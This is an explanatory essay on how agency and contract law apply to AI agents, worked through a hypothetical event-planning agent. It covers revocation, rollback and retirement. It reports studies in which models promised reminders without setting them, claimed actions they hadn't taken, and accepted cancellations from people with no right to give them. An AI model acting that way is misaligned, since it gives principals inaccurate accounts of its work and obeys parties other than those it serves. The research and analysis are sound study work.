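Under section 3.11, an agent's apparent authority doesn't end just because its actual authority has. It lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe the agent still has actual authority. The section sets no fixed period. A clear message from the principal would normally end apparent authority at once, and so might an order from the agent so strange that the outsider should ask questions.

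A principal who did nothing wrong can remain liable for an agent's purchases after losing mental capacity, as the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879) shows. As Higgins recounts it, a husband told a tradesman that his wife could order goods on credit and that he would pay. He later lost his mental capacity and went into a mental home, but his wife went on ordering boots and shoes from the tradesman, who knew nothing of the illness. When the husband recovered, the tradesman sued him for the price and won.

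The three appeal judges reached the same result for different reasons. One held that the wife's authority had ended but that the husband should bear the loss, because his earlier statement had led to it. Another found it unnecessary to decide whether her authority had ended, since the husband was liable for orders made before the tradesman had notice. The third thought that a less severe illness didn't end authority. Only the second reason closely resembles the modern rule.

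*Yonge v Toynbee* (1910) put the loss on the agents instead. A man facing a defamation claim instructed solicitors to defend him and told the other side's solicitors that he had done so. He lost mental capacity before the case began, but his solicitors didn't know and filed a defence for him. When they found out, they told the other side, which asked the court to make the solicitors pay the costs of the wasted proceedings. The Court of Appeal ordered them to pay, although they hadn't known about his incapacity when they filed the defence.

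They were liable under an implied promise, usually called a warranty of authority. Anyone who acts as an agent promises the other side that they have the authority they claim. A 2005 judgment quoted in 33 Bedford Row's *Solicitor issuing claim without authority (Collatory Case)* confirms that *Yonge* rests on this promise. The Court of Appeal's *Knight Frank LLP v Du Haney* (2011) adds that the liability is strict, so it applies even to an agent who was careful and acted in good faith.

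The two cases are hard to reconcile. In both, the principal had told the other side about the agent while he was well, and nobody told them when he became ill. Higgins suggests asking whether the principal could have made the transaction in person despite his illness. A person without capacity could make a binding purchase from a seller who didn't know about the illness, so an agent could still make one for him. If the law bars a person in that condition from taking a step, an agent shouldn't be able to take it either.

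American and English law also differ on when an agent's authority ends if the principal loses capacity. In England it ends automatically and immediately, according to Today's Conveyancer's summary of a High Court judgment. Under the American Restatement, the solicitors in *Yonge* would have kept their actual authority until they had notice of the incapacity, and would probably have had nothing to pay.

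### Whether software can be an agent

The Restatement doesn't count a computer program as an agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes its commentary, which describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kleinberger takes the same view, even of a program that serves as an intermediary between people. An agent in law is a person or organisation that can agree to act, owe duties and pay compensation, none of which a program can do.

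Strictly, then, sections 3.06 to 3.13 don't apply to the planner. It can't have notice of a revocation in the legal sense, and it can't renounce its role. The rules do apply to the people around it, such as an employee who uses it to place the firm's orders.

Kolt notes that the commentary limits its statement to "at present", which leaves room for change. The commentary also cites only one article in support and omits earlier opposing scholarship. One scholar argued in 1997 that if a business uses a computer as it would a human agent, the law should treat the two alike.

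Legislators have mostly avoided this dispute by treating what a program does as the act of a person. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if nobody knew of or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. That condition leaves open how to decide whose action it was. Neither statute makes programs legal agents. Kleinberger calls the phrase "electronic agent", which also appears in a related uniform act, "oxymoronic" from the viewpoint of agency law.

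Under the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute the actions of an automated system. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. One party can't rely on an automated action if the other couldn't reasonably have expected it and the first knew or should have known that it was unexpected. The Model Law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

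*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) discusses two cases in which the actions of automated systems had legal consequences for those who used them. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court upheld trades made by computer programs, although no person had approved each trade.

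### The case for agency doctrine and the doubts about it

Kolt turns to agency law because its central problems recur with AI. An AI agent may know things its user doesn't, has to interpret vague instructions, may serve interests other than the user's, and can pass work to other agents. Judges have dealt with all these problems in human agents for centuries. Kolt uses the doctrine to analyse these problems but doesn't directly examine how a court should apply it to an AI agent.

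Other scholars would go further. Kolt cites the argument that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes depart from their instructions, so unpredictable software doesn't present it with a new kind of problem. Kolt suggests that the case for applying the doctrine may grow stronger as systems become more autonomous.

Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, sees a danger in applying agency law to software. A principal isn't liable for acts outside an agent's actual and apparent authority, so a user might escape responsibility when a system behaved most unexpectedly, and the supplier couldn't recover anything from the software. Treating the program as the user's instrument avoids this problem.

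Desai and Riedl doubt that agency law should apply directly to AI agents. A program doesn't consent to a relationship or fear damages or prison, so the usual ways of disciplining an agent don't work. They use the doctrine to identify harms to avoid, then look for engineering solutions. A human agent can hide the limits of their authority from a seller, but developers can build a system that requires the seller to know who the principal is and how far the authority extends. For a revoked agent, that could mean checking its authority before every order, though this would help only with sellers whose systems took part.

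*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, raises a different objection. Agency law expects an agent to be loyal to its principal, but the company that trains a model, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds on it and the user all shape what the program does. The paper also rejects the idea that the program could be a subagent, meaning someone an agent appoints to do part of the work. The software can't put the principal's interests before those of the agent who appointed it, as a subagent must, and it can't be personally liable, which the paper argues is also required.

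On this view, only the company that provides the service could plausibly be the legal agent. In the paper's example, a literary agency uses AI to pitch manuscripts to publishers. An author who hires the company has an agency relationship with it, not with its software. But if a program acts under the user's own name, as when a coding tool updates the user's blog, there is no agency relationship, according to the paper.

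The planner is closer to the second case, because it writes from the firm's address and in the firm's name. Ending the firm's contract with the software provider would therefore not be enough to warn suppliers. They think they are dealing with the planning firm and may never have heard of the provider.

### Revoked on Monday, ordering on Tuesday

Suppose the firm's owner withdraws the planner on Monday. The owner tells the staff that the planner may no longer buy anything and revokes its access to the payment service. Nobody tells the linen company, which has filled the planner's orders for eight months and billed the firm. The sub-agent that handles mail has its own credentials. On Tuesday it sends an order for $900 of tablecloths and napkins on account, and the linen company accepts.

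If the planner were a human assistant who had learned of the revocation, the answer would be fairly clear. The assistant would have had no actual authority on Tuesday. But the firm had paid for eight months of similar orders, so the linen company still had good reason to believe that the assistant could place another. The firm would therefore have to honour the order, and could then try to recover its loss from the assistant.

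The result would probably be the same with software, but the reasoning is simpler because the planner is the firm's instrument and its order counts as the firm's own. The firm could object that it had stopped using the planner for purchases on Monday, and the Model Law is unclear on whether a person still "uses" a system after trying to withdraw it. But the reasoning in *Drew v Nunn* suggests that the firm should bear the loss, because it left part of the system running under its own name and was the only one who could have warned the linen company.

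Notice would have changed the outcome if it had reached the linen company in time:

| What happens | Can the linen company rely on the order? |
|---|---|
| It hears nothing and the order looks normal | Probably yes |
| The firm's warning arrives on Monday | No |
| The warning arrives on Tuesday, after it has accepted | Probably yes for this order, but not for later ones |
| It hears nothing, but the order is for 50 times the usual amount | Doubtful, since it should have asked |
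| Its own system checks the planner's credential and finds it revoked | Probably not |

The Model Law's rule on unexpected actions would give the same result for the second row, because after a warning the linen company would know that the firm didn't expect any more orders from the planner.

The difference between a person and a program matters most when the supplier can't recover from the firm. Suppose a human assistant who has lost their job orders flowers for the firm from a florist that has never dealt with it. If nothing the firm did led the florist to trust the assistant, the florist can't make the firm pay, but it can sue the assistant for breach of the warranty of authority. If a program had placed the order, the florist would have no such claim and would go unpaid unless it could show that the order was the firm's own act.

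*Drew v Nunn* had a similar gap for a different reason. The tradesman couldn't have sued the wife instead, because English law at the time didn't let a married woman make contracts. One of the judges said she would otherwise have been personally liable.

### Legal notice and technical revocation

A firm ending an agent's authority needs both technical revocation, such as cancelling a token, and legal notice, because either can fail where the other works. Revocation changes what a service will accept, and notice affects what outsiders can reasonably believe about the agent's authority.

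Revoking the payment credential on Monday protected the firm's account but didn't prevent an order on credit, because the linen company sends goods when it recognises the firm's name in an email, without checking the planner's credentials. If the firm had instead warned the linen company but left the payment credential active, the linen company couldn't have relied on a new order, but the planner could still have sent it money that the firm would have had to get back.

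Technical revocation is faster than notice, since one change can block many requests, while a firm may have to warn every supplier separately. Notice has wider reach, because it works on people who never check a credential. They also need different evidence, since a server log can show when a token stopped working, but the firm would need a reply or a delivery record to show that a supplier had received its warning.

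Before stopping the planner, the firm should therefore use the planner's ledger and sent mail to list everyone who might act on its messages. The warning should name every address that the planner and its sub-agents use, give the time from which suppliers should refuse new orders, and say whom to call. It should also say that it applies only to new orders, because a supplier might otherwise assume that the firm is cancelling existing ones.

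### Revocation terms agreed in advance

Blycha and colleagues want the firm and its suppliers to settle these questions before anything goes wrong. Their proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would register each AI agent to an identifiable person or organisation. Contracts would pair ordinary legal wording with code, and a checkpoint on each side would apply the code before an agent's action went ahead.

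The parties would agree on what triggers a revocation. Examples include a breach of contract, an instruction from the principal, an unauthorised update to what the agent has learned, and a copy of the agent that nobody has registered. Once a revocation took effect:

1. The control system would invalidate the agent's credentials and every credential derived from them, including those of its sub-agents.
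2. It would send the revocation to the other parties' checkpoints, which would refuse any further action under those credentials.
3. A log would record when the legal authority ended and when the agent actually stopped, so that the parties could measure the gap.

A supplier might miss the revocation message, so credentials would also expire, limiting how long the supplier could rely on a revoked credential. The contract could state that a recorded revocation counts as notice and specify who pays for orders placed before the revocation arrived. A supplier that had agreed to check credentials but went ahead after a failed check would struggle to show that it reasonably believed the agent still had authority.

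The proposal also lets the parties narrow an agent's authority where ending it would cause serious loss. A firm that still needs the planner to sort out unfinished business might withdraw its power to place new orders but let it keep answering suppliers and canceling bookings. But a private limit has the same weakness as a private revocation, because a linen company that doesn't know about the limit can still treat the planner's order as authorized.

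A contract may give one side time to correct a breach before revocation takes effect. That delay is reasonable for a late payment but dangerous when an agent is buying things by mistake. Under the Restatement, a principal can revoke ordinary authority at once, even if it promised to wait. A control system that enforced the waiting period would keep accepting the agent's credentials after its legal authority had ended. The contract should let the principal's own order to stop take effect immediately.

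Blycha and colleagues assume that an AI agent can keep apparent authority after a revocation, but the sources they cite, the Restatement and *Drew v Nunn*, concern human agents. They leave open whether a credential shown to a supplier is itself a statement by the principal that the agent has authority. If it is, a credential with overly broad limits could create the belief in the agent's authority that the firm wanted to prevent. They are testing the architecture in simulations but haven't yet published results.

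The scheme also can't bind people who haven't joined it. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that legislators would have to decide whether an entry in the register counts as notice to everyone else. A linen company that takes its orders by email would have no checkpoint and no reason to consult a register, so the firm would still have to write to the company.

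## Contracts and promises still owed when the agent stops

Ending an agent's authority prevents new contracts but leaves existing ones in force. If the planner booked hotel rooms last month, the firm has to pay for them whether the planner is running, paused or deleted. Restoring the firm's records to an earlier date does not cancel a contract either. To get out of one, the firm needs the other side's agreement or a right to cancel under the contract or the general law.

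### Whose contract it is

When an agent makes an authorized contract for a disclosed principal, the contract binds the principal and, according to Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025), usually doesn't bind the agent. A principal is disclosed if the other side knows that it is dealing with an agent and knows whom the agent represents. If the planner booked the rooms in the firm's name, the firm would still owe the hotel even if the planner were deleted, just as it would if a human assistant had made the booking and then resigned.

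Hiding the firm's name wouldn't help it avoid liability. Suppose the planner signs its emails "Alex Reed" and never mentions the firm. A human Alex would be personally liable to the hotel, but here there is no Alex to sue, so the hotel would make its claim against the firm. Under the rules in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, the firm, as an undisclosed principal, couldn't rely on private instructions that gave the planner less authority than the hotel would reasonably have expected if it had known about the firm.

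The promise to give the caterer an answer by Friday is harder to classify. English and American courts normally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return. The firm probably has a contract if the caterer agreed to keep the evening free in exchange for a definite answer, but probably not if the planner just said it would let the caterer know. Even then, an American court might compensate a caterer that turned away other work because of the promise.

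The firm may want another planning company to take over the outing. Lawyers distinguish three ways of doing this:

- **Assignment** transfers a right. The firm can usually assign its right to the theatre seats without asking the theatre, unless the contract forbids it.
- **Delegation** passes on the work of performing a duty. The other company can agree to pay the coach bill, but if it doesn't pay, the firm still owes the money.
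- **Novation** replaces one party to the contract with a new one. The coach company has to agree, and the firm then owes it nothing more.

A firm that wants to be free of a debt needs novation or the creditor's agreement to give up the debt. Replacing the planner with another of the firm's own agents requires neither, because the firm remains the party to the contract.

### Quoine v B2C2

An operator that controls all the relevant records can still break a contract by rolling them back, as the Singapore Court of Appeal held in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It also did about 98% of the exchange's market-making, placing standing offers to buy and sell so that other customers could trade. A program set Quoine's prices from the prices on other exchanges.

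1. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to this program. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped offering to trade ether for bitcoin.
2. Customers gradually used up the existing offers. By 19 April so few remained that the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
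3. B2C2, a trading company, had a program that normally based its prices on the 20 best offers on the exchange. When there were too few, it fell back on a built-in price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04.
4. The exchange matched the two sides in 13 trades, at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 sold some 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, and received about 3,092 bitcoin.
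5. Quoine noticed the next day, cancelled the trades and reversed the entries in the accounts.

B2C2 sued, and four of the five appeal judges held that Quoine had broken its contract. Quoine's user agreement described the filling of an order as "irreversible", and the majority held that this applied to Quoine as well as its customers. Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that said it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the statement wasn't part of the contract because Quoine had posted it without telling customers that it changed their terms. The majority added that the clause didn't cover these trades anyway, because it applied only when a system failure made the price differ from what the customer had intended, and both programs had worked as designed.

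Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. The two customers had believed they would trade near the market price. The majority held that their mistake was to assume the exchange would work properly. This wasn't a mistake about a term, because the programs had offered and accepted exactly the prices in the contracts.

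The majority compared this with an English case, *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008). An employee of one company settled a shipping claim for the wrong amount because of an error in the date the ship finished unloading. The other company's employee noticed and kept quiet, but the settlement stood because the unloading date wasn't one of its terms.

The judges also had to decide whose knowledge counted, since nobody knew about the trades when they happened. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. The majority therefore looked at what its programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew from when he wrote it until the trades. They asked whether he knew that only someone making a mistake would accept the 10-bitcoin price, and whether he had set it to exploit such a mistake. The evidence was that he had added the price mainly to keep the program running and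 to protect B2C2 from unexpected events.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2 had noticed, and at 6:15 the next morning it emailed Quoine under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and thought Quoine should have been able to cancel the trades, since the error was obvious and reversing it would harm nobody else. The majority replied that the email showed only what B2C2 thought after the trades, and that the parties had chosen to trade without anyone reviewing the terms.

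The trial judge declined to order Quoine to return the bitcoin to B2C2, because its price had risen so much by the time of the trial that the judge thought returning it would cause Quoine substantial hardship. The judge left damages to be decided later.

### Rolling back an agent's deals

The planning firm can't edit the theatre's accounts as Quoine edited B2C2's, but it could ask its card company to reverse a payment. Suppose the planner has paid for 80 seats, and the owner wants a refund for the 20 that the client doesn't need. On the majority's reasoning, the firm has no right to a refund, because both sides agreed on the number of seats and the price, and the firm's error was about how many people were coming. As in *Statoil*, the contract would probably stand even if the theatre had noticed the error. Mance's test wouldn't help the firm much either, because an order for 80 seats at the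 normal price doesn't look like a breakdown.

It's less clear how the court's approach to knowledge would apply to an agent based on a language model. No programmer chose 80, and the same instructions might produce a different order on another day. The trial judge expected the law to develop for programs that could be said to have minds of their own. But the majority also considered what the person running the program knew, up to the moment the contract was made. If the firm's owner saw that a hotel's website was mistakenly offering $200 rooms for $2 and left the planner running to book them, the hotel would have a strong argument that the bookings were void.

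The safest way to keep a right to reverse an agent's deals is to agree on it beforehand. The firm could ask for free cancellation within 24 hours, or for a term requiring an employee to confirm orders above a certain size. The Quoine decision suggests that a notice on the firm's own website wouldn't be enough if the theatre never saw it. The decision doesn't bind courts outside Singapore, though they may find it persuasive.

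### A formal account of commitments

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs deal with one another, have developed a notation for obligations. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defined a commitment as a relation between a debtor, a creditor, a condition to be achieved and a group whose rules govern the dealings between them. Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh (2013), in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, use a form that leaves out the group and adds a trigger:

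C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent).

The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. If the planner promised an answer in return for a quote, its promise to the caterer would be

C(firm, caterer, the caterer sends a quote, the firm answers by the end of Friday).

Singh's six operations describe what can happen to it.

| Operation | Who can perform it | Example |
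|---|---|---|
| Create | the debtor | the planner makes the promise for the firm |
| Discharge | the debtor, by achieving the result | the firm says yes or no |
| Cancel | the debtor, within the group's rules | the firm says that it won't answer |
| Release | the creditor or the group | the caterer says that it no longer needs an answer |
| Assign | the creditor, if authorised, or the group | the caterer sells its business, and the firm now owes the buyer an answer |
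| Delegate | the new debtor or the group | another planning company takes on the duty to answer |

In this account, delegation doesn't require the creditor's consent. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, keeps the original debtor "ultimately responsible", as does the legal rule on delegation. In a novation, the caterer would release the firm, and the other company would create a new commitment to the caterer.

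A commitment is conditional until its antecedent comes true and detached afterwards. In Meneguzzi and colleagues' life cycle, a debtor can cancel a commitment without violating it only while it is conditional. The firm could therefore have withdrawn freely before the caterer sent the quote. Now that the quote has arrived, only the caterer can release the firm from its commitment.

Singh also requires that commitments be judged by what happens in the world, not by what any agent believes. Erasing the planner's memory of the promise therefore has no effect on the promise, since forgetting isn't one of the six operations. The same principle makes it easier to keep a promise after the agent stops. In *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, Yolum and Singh define the rules of an exchange by the commitments it creates instead of a fixed sequence of messages. Under such rules, an employee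 can discharge the commitment by phoning the caterer with an answer, just as the planner could have done by email.

In a related theory from the early 1990s, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed that an agent can't silently abandon a goal it pursues jointly with other agents. If it concludes that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant, it must make sure its partners know. Nicholas Jennings called such rules conventions in *Commitments and Conventions* (1993). They specify when an agent should reconsider a commitment and what it must then tell the others.

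If the client cancels the outing, the planner should tell the coach agent so that it stops collecting quotes. But if the owner has already stopped the planner, it can't send this message. Whoever stops an agent therefore has to take over its duty to inform its partners, or arrange for another program to do so.

### How well agents keep track of their promises

An agent can make a promise that nothing in its software will carry out. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". When the models had no tools and no information about whether they would run again, four small open models failed in 45.9% of responses, either by making a promise they couldn't keep or by claiming to have done something they hadn't. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%.

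Tang and colleagues call a promise anchored if the agent uses a tool in the same turn to make it real, for example by setting a reminder. Even with suitable tools, every model they tested sometimes promised a reminder without setting one. If the planner did this with the caterer, the promise would appear in its sent mail but not in its task list, and an owner who checked only the list would miss it.

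Agents also have trouble with cancellations. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a workplace chat assistant that promises a colleague, Alice, to do something later, such as booking a room once the agenda is final. Someone then tells it not to. Only Alice, or someone authorised by her or by company policy, can release the assistant from its promise. A manager can't do so by rank alone.

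The six models made two opposite errors. After Alice herself had cancelled, the small Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the promise in 69% of runs, sometimes after acknowledging the cancellation. Larger models kept track of cancellations but accepted them from almost anyone. When another colleague cancelled directly, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs. Adding a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel raised GPT-6.1 Sol's overall accuracy from 50% to 81%, but it didn't stop the smaller models from carrying out cancelled promises.

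Wei and colleagues then let five of the models keep their own ledger of commitments. With the ledger alone, Qwen3.5-9B carried out promises it had been validly released from in 6% of runs, down from 67%. But when someone with no right to give a release spoke, the five models recorded one anyway in 42% to 85% of runs. Combining the ledger with the policy worked better than the policy alone for every model, and raised GPT-6 Luna's accuracy from 49% to 83%. The workplace was simulated, with scripted colleagues, so these figures don't predict error rates in a real office.

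The planner's owner cannot release the promise to the caterer, just as Alice's manager cannot release hers. If the owner writes "forget the caterer", the planner may obey, but the firm is then cancelling its own commitment. The ledger should record the promise as one the firm still has to settle.

### Paying a fixed price for release

The firm can make a contract easier to leave by agreeing on the price of leaving in advance. Sandholm and Lesser proposed such contracts for automated negotiation in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*. Either side can withdraw by paying the other a fixed penalty, and a larger penalty commits that side more strongly.

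Suppose serving the supper would cost the caterer $3,000. There is a 30% chance that someone will ask it to cater a wedding that evening, for a profit of $4,000. Otherwise it will have no other work. The firm can book an equivalent supper elsewhere for $4,100 today or $4,400 at the last minute.

| | No contract with each other | Binding contract at $4,000 | Same price, $500 for the caterer to leave |
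|---|---|---|---|
| Caterer's expected profit | $1,200 | $1,000 | $1,750 |
| Firm's expected cost | $4,100 | $4,000 | $3,970 |

The caterer would refuse the binding contract because it does better by waiting for the wedding. It would accept only a price of at least $4,200, which is more than the firm would pay. If the caterer can leave the contract by paying the firm $500, its expected profit is 0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × ($4,000 − $500) = $1,750. The firm's expected cost is 0.7 × $4,000 + 0.3 × ($4,400 − $500) = $3,970. Both do better than they would without a contract, as they would with any penalty between about $67 and $2,333.

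The two sides may still try to outwait each other. If the firm can also leave for $500 and both want out, each would prefer the other to leave first, because the one who waits collects the penalty instead of paying it. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser) analyses this reluctance to leave first, and *Leveled-Commitment Contracting* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2002) shows that these contracts can raise everyone's expected payoff despite it.

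For an operator, the main advantage of exit fees is that they make the cost of stopping known. If every contract in the planner's ledger has one, the owner can add up the fees before deciding whether to abandon the outing. Courts in some countries won't enforce a sum that merely punishes a breach, so the contract should present the payment as a reasonable cancellation fee. The planner's promise to the caterer has no exit fee, so the firm has to answer the caterer or ask to be released.

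### The promise to the caterer

**Pause.** The owner pauses the planner on Wednesday afternoon and intends to resume it on Monday. Meneguzzi and colleagues' life cycle for commitments includes a suspended state, but pausing the program doesn't put the promise in that state, because the caterer hasn't agreed to wait. If nobody answers by the end of Friday, the firm has broken its promise.

An employee can prevent this by phoning on Friday to order supper for 60. The employee must then record the answer in the ledger before the planner resumes. Otherwise the planner may find the promise still open on Monday and send its own acceptance for 80, which the caterer could reasonably treat as a larger order.

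The owner rolls the planner back to a four-week-old copy to remove the false guest count, but that copy has no record of the caterer. On Friday the planner either sends nothing or notices that the outing has no supper and books one elsewhere. If the caterer's agent asks for the promised answer, the planner may reply that the firm never promised one. It also can't tell a genuine reminder from a supplier's invented claim, because it has no record of what the firm promised.

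Wu and colleagues leave messages in transit out of their model of checkpoints, but a restored agent may well receive one. A revised quote the caterer sent just before the restore would reach a planner that has no record of asking for a quote.

Rollback can also revive a promise that the other side has released. Suppose the planner had promised the client that it would order champagne once the theatre was confirmed, and the client told it last week not to. The restored ledger shows the promise as open, so the planner may order the champagne anyway. Wei and colleagues tested something similar by giving agents a list that still showed a promise as open after its release. Gemma, one of the smaller models, carried out released promises in 74% of runs with the list, compared with 53% without it.

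**Retirement.** If the planner will never run again, somebody else has to settle the promise. Ideally, an employee answers by Friday. If the firm can't decide in time, it can ask the caterer for an extension or a release. If the caterer refuses, telling it that no answer is coming is still better than silence, because it can then accept other work. If another company is taking over the outing, the firm should get the caterer's agreement to the change and not assume that the new company's promise replaces its own.

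### Where to keep the ledger

The ledger of commitments must be stored outside the state that a rollback restores. If the ledger is rolled back too, the firm loses its evidence of what the planner promised the caterer, but the caterer will still hold the firm to it. After a restore, the planner should check the ledger first, as a domain controller checks the identifier kept outside its snapshot.

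As with payments in TrustBound, the software that sends the planner's messages should record each promise before sending the message. A crash may then leave an entry for a promise the caterer never received, but an employee can check this. Each entry also needs a status, the name of whoever last changed it and the message that justified the change. The planner should be able to add entries but not delete them, and the software should accept a release from a promise only from the creditor or someone the creditor has authorised.

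A ledger outside the rollback should preserve what the planner told others, even when it was wrong. If the planner mistakenly told the caterer to expect 80 guests, the entry should still give 80 after the restore, because the caterer may already have planned for that number. The owner can add a correction once somebody has given the caterer the right number. If the entry also links to its source records, as Ding and colleagues recommend, the owner can find every other promise that relied on the same false guest count.

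## Retiring an agent for good

Suppose the planning firm retires its planner for good. No later session will open the ledger and notice an unpaid bill, so the firm has to find and close everything itself. It has to do this in the right order, because some steps destroy what others need.

### Seven steps in order

1. **List what is open.** The list covers contracts, promises, pending payments, scheduled jobs, sub-agents, credentials and copies of the planner's memory. Much of this information sits in accounts that only the planner's logins can open, so the firm should make the list while they still work.
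2. **Refuse new business.** The firm withdraws the planner's permission to start anything and switches off its triggers, or gives the jobs to somebody else. Otherwise the list keeps growing while employees work through it.
3. **Tell the counterparties.** Notice ends the planner's apparent authority and gives suppliers a person to deal with. Their replies may also reveal promises that the list missed, which is a good reason to write to them before settling anything.
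4. **Settle or transfer what is open.** An employee pays, cancels, asks for a release or, if another company is taking over, arranges a novation.
5. **Withdraw the credentials.** This includes the sub-agents' credentials. Where providers can supply the evidence, the firm should also establish quiescence.
6. **Remove the identity.** The planner's accounts and registrations go once no refund or cancellation depends on them.
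7. **Delete or archive the memory.** This comes last because every earlier step uses it.

If the planner is doing harm, the firm revokes its credentials first and settles the open business through the separate recovery permission.

### Credentials withdrawn too early and schedules missed

If the owner revokes the planner's credentials on Wednesday afternoon, before anybody has made a list, employees can't sign in to the accounts they need to cancel the coach or look up the hotel's refund terms.

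The effect on the two sub-agents depends on whose tokens they use. If they share the planner's, they stop too, but replies keep arriving in a mailbox that nobody can open. One might be from a guest with a nut allergy, and another a coach quote that expires on Thursday. If the sub-agents have their own tokens, they keep running, and one continues to collect coach quotes for a planner that no longer runs.

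The scheduler is a separate program, so the Monday flower order can go wrong in two ways. If the scheduler signs in with the planner's account, the order fails, the error message goes to the closed mailbox, and the firm finds out when its regular clients ask where their flowers are. If it uses a card saved with the florist, the firm keeps sending flowers and paying for them.

A weekly order will show up on the next card statement, but a job that runs once a year, such as renewing a venue membership, could stay hidden for months. The firm should therefore search every scheduler and ask its suppliers about standing orders, rather than rely on the list in the planner's memory.

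### Revoking a session and removing an identity

Revoking a session ends an agent's current access, while de-provisioning permanently removes its identity and everything that identity entitles it to. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that an identity may keep its registrations and trust relationships after a revocation. A compromised identity therefore remains a dormant threat.

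For example, the owner could end the planner's session on a hotel booking site but leave the planner listed there as an authorised buyer for the firm. Anyone who could start a new session for the planner could then book rooms.

South compares removing an agent from a company's systems with the departure of an employee:

1. The company deletes the agent's identity from its identity provider, the central service that manages its logins. This also invalidates the agent's credentials.
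2. The identity provider notifies every outside service that accepts its logins.
3. Each service removes the agent from its access lists.
4. The company transfers or shuts down whatever the agent owned, such as stored files.

Many companies use a standard called SCIM to create and remove staff accounts automatically. A draft extension would give agents their own kind of record, so one delete command could start this process. For consumer products, South expects the user to start the process, for example by deleting a custom agent.

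The process reaches only participating services, which leaves out suppliers who accept orders by email. A hotel may also still need the planner's account to match a refund to a booking. South treats de-provisioning mainly as a response to a compromise or the end of an agent's life, where speed and completeness matter most. In a planned retirement, the firm can settle the bookings before de-provisioning the agent.

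The firm should keep the agent's identity in the logs after removing it from access lists. South also recommends audit trails that record which agent acted and who authorised it, and those entries are useless if the identifier no longer refers to anything. The firm shouldn't give the old identifier to a new agent either, because the logs would no longer distinguish the two, and the new agent might gain permissions that some service still grants to the old identifier.

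### How a company winds up

Company law has an established procedure for ending something that still has unfinished business. Under the Delaware Code, which governs many large American companies, a dissolved company continues to exist for three years, or longer if a court orders it. During that time it can sue and be sued, sell its property, pay its debts and distribute what is left to its shareholders, but it can't carry on the business it was founded to do.

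The company can follow an optional procedure that treats claims differently according to how much it knows about them.

| Kind of claim | What the dissolved company does |
|---|---|
| Known | sends the claimant a notice with a deadline at least 60 days away; a claimant who receives it and misses the deadline loses the claim |
| Disputed | rejects the claim within 90 days of receiving it; the claimant then has 120 days to sue |
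| Contractual, but dependent on a future event | offers security, such as money set aside in case the claim falls due |
| Unknown, but likely to emerge | asks a court how much to set aside for claims likely to emerge within five years, which the court can extend to ten |

A company that doesn't use this procedure must make reasonable provision for claims likely to emerge within ten years. In either case, the company must pay creditors before shareholders.

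Somebody must also remain reachable. When a company dissolves, its registered agent, the person who receives legal papers for it, loses that role, and a state official accepts and forwards the papers instead. In *Anderson v. Krafft Murphy* (2013), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the dissolution statutes set no general time limit on outsiders' claims. If a lawsuit begins after the winding-up period, the company can act only through a court-appointed receiver or trustee.

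The planning firm can use much of this. It can let an employee or a recovery program finish old business for a fixed period without starting anything new. It can write to every supplier on its list and keep its $200 reserve for the unresolved hotel deposit. It should also keep the planner's mailbox open and have somebody read it, because some promises won't be on the list. Delaware courts can appoint either a company's own directors or an outsider to wind it up, and a firm retiring a faulty agent needs an outsider to wind up the agent's business.

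The comparison fails because the firm owes the money, not the planner. A dissolving company has its own assets and debts, and the rules stop shareholders from emptying it before creditors are paid. The planner has no assets or legal personality. Its contracts belong to the firm, which continues to exist, so a creditor loses nothing when the planner disappears. The firm also can't cut off claims by writing "reply within 60 days", because Delaware's deadline gets its force from the statute.

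The firm can lose the information in the planner's records. These records are somewhat like a company's assets, because the firm needs them to meet claims and shouldn't dispose of them until it has done so.

### When the model changes and the agent continues

Sometimes only the model is retired, and the agent keeps its memory and contracts. Model providers regularly force such changes. In *Model deprecations*, its list of retirement dates, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. Since April 2026, Anthropic has set retirement dates for five Claude models, each of which will have lasted 12 to 15 months, going by the dates in their names. An event-planning agent with a two-year client contract would have to change models at least once.

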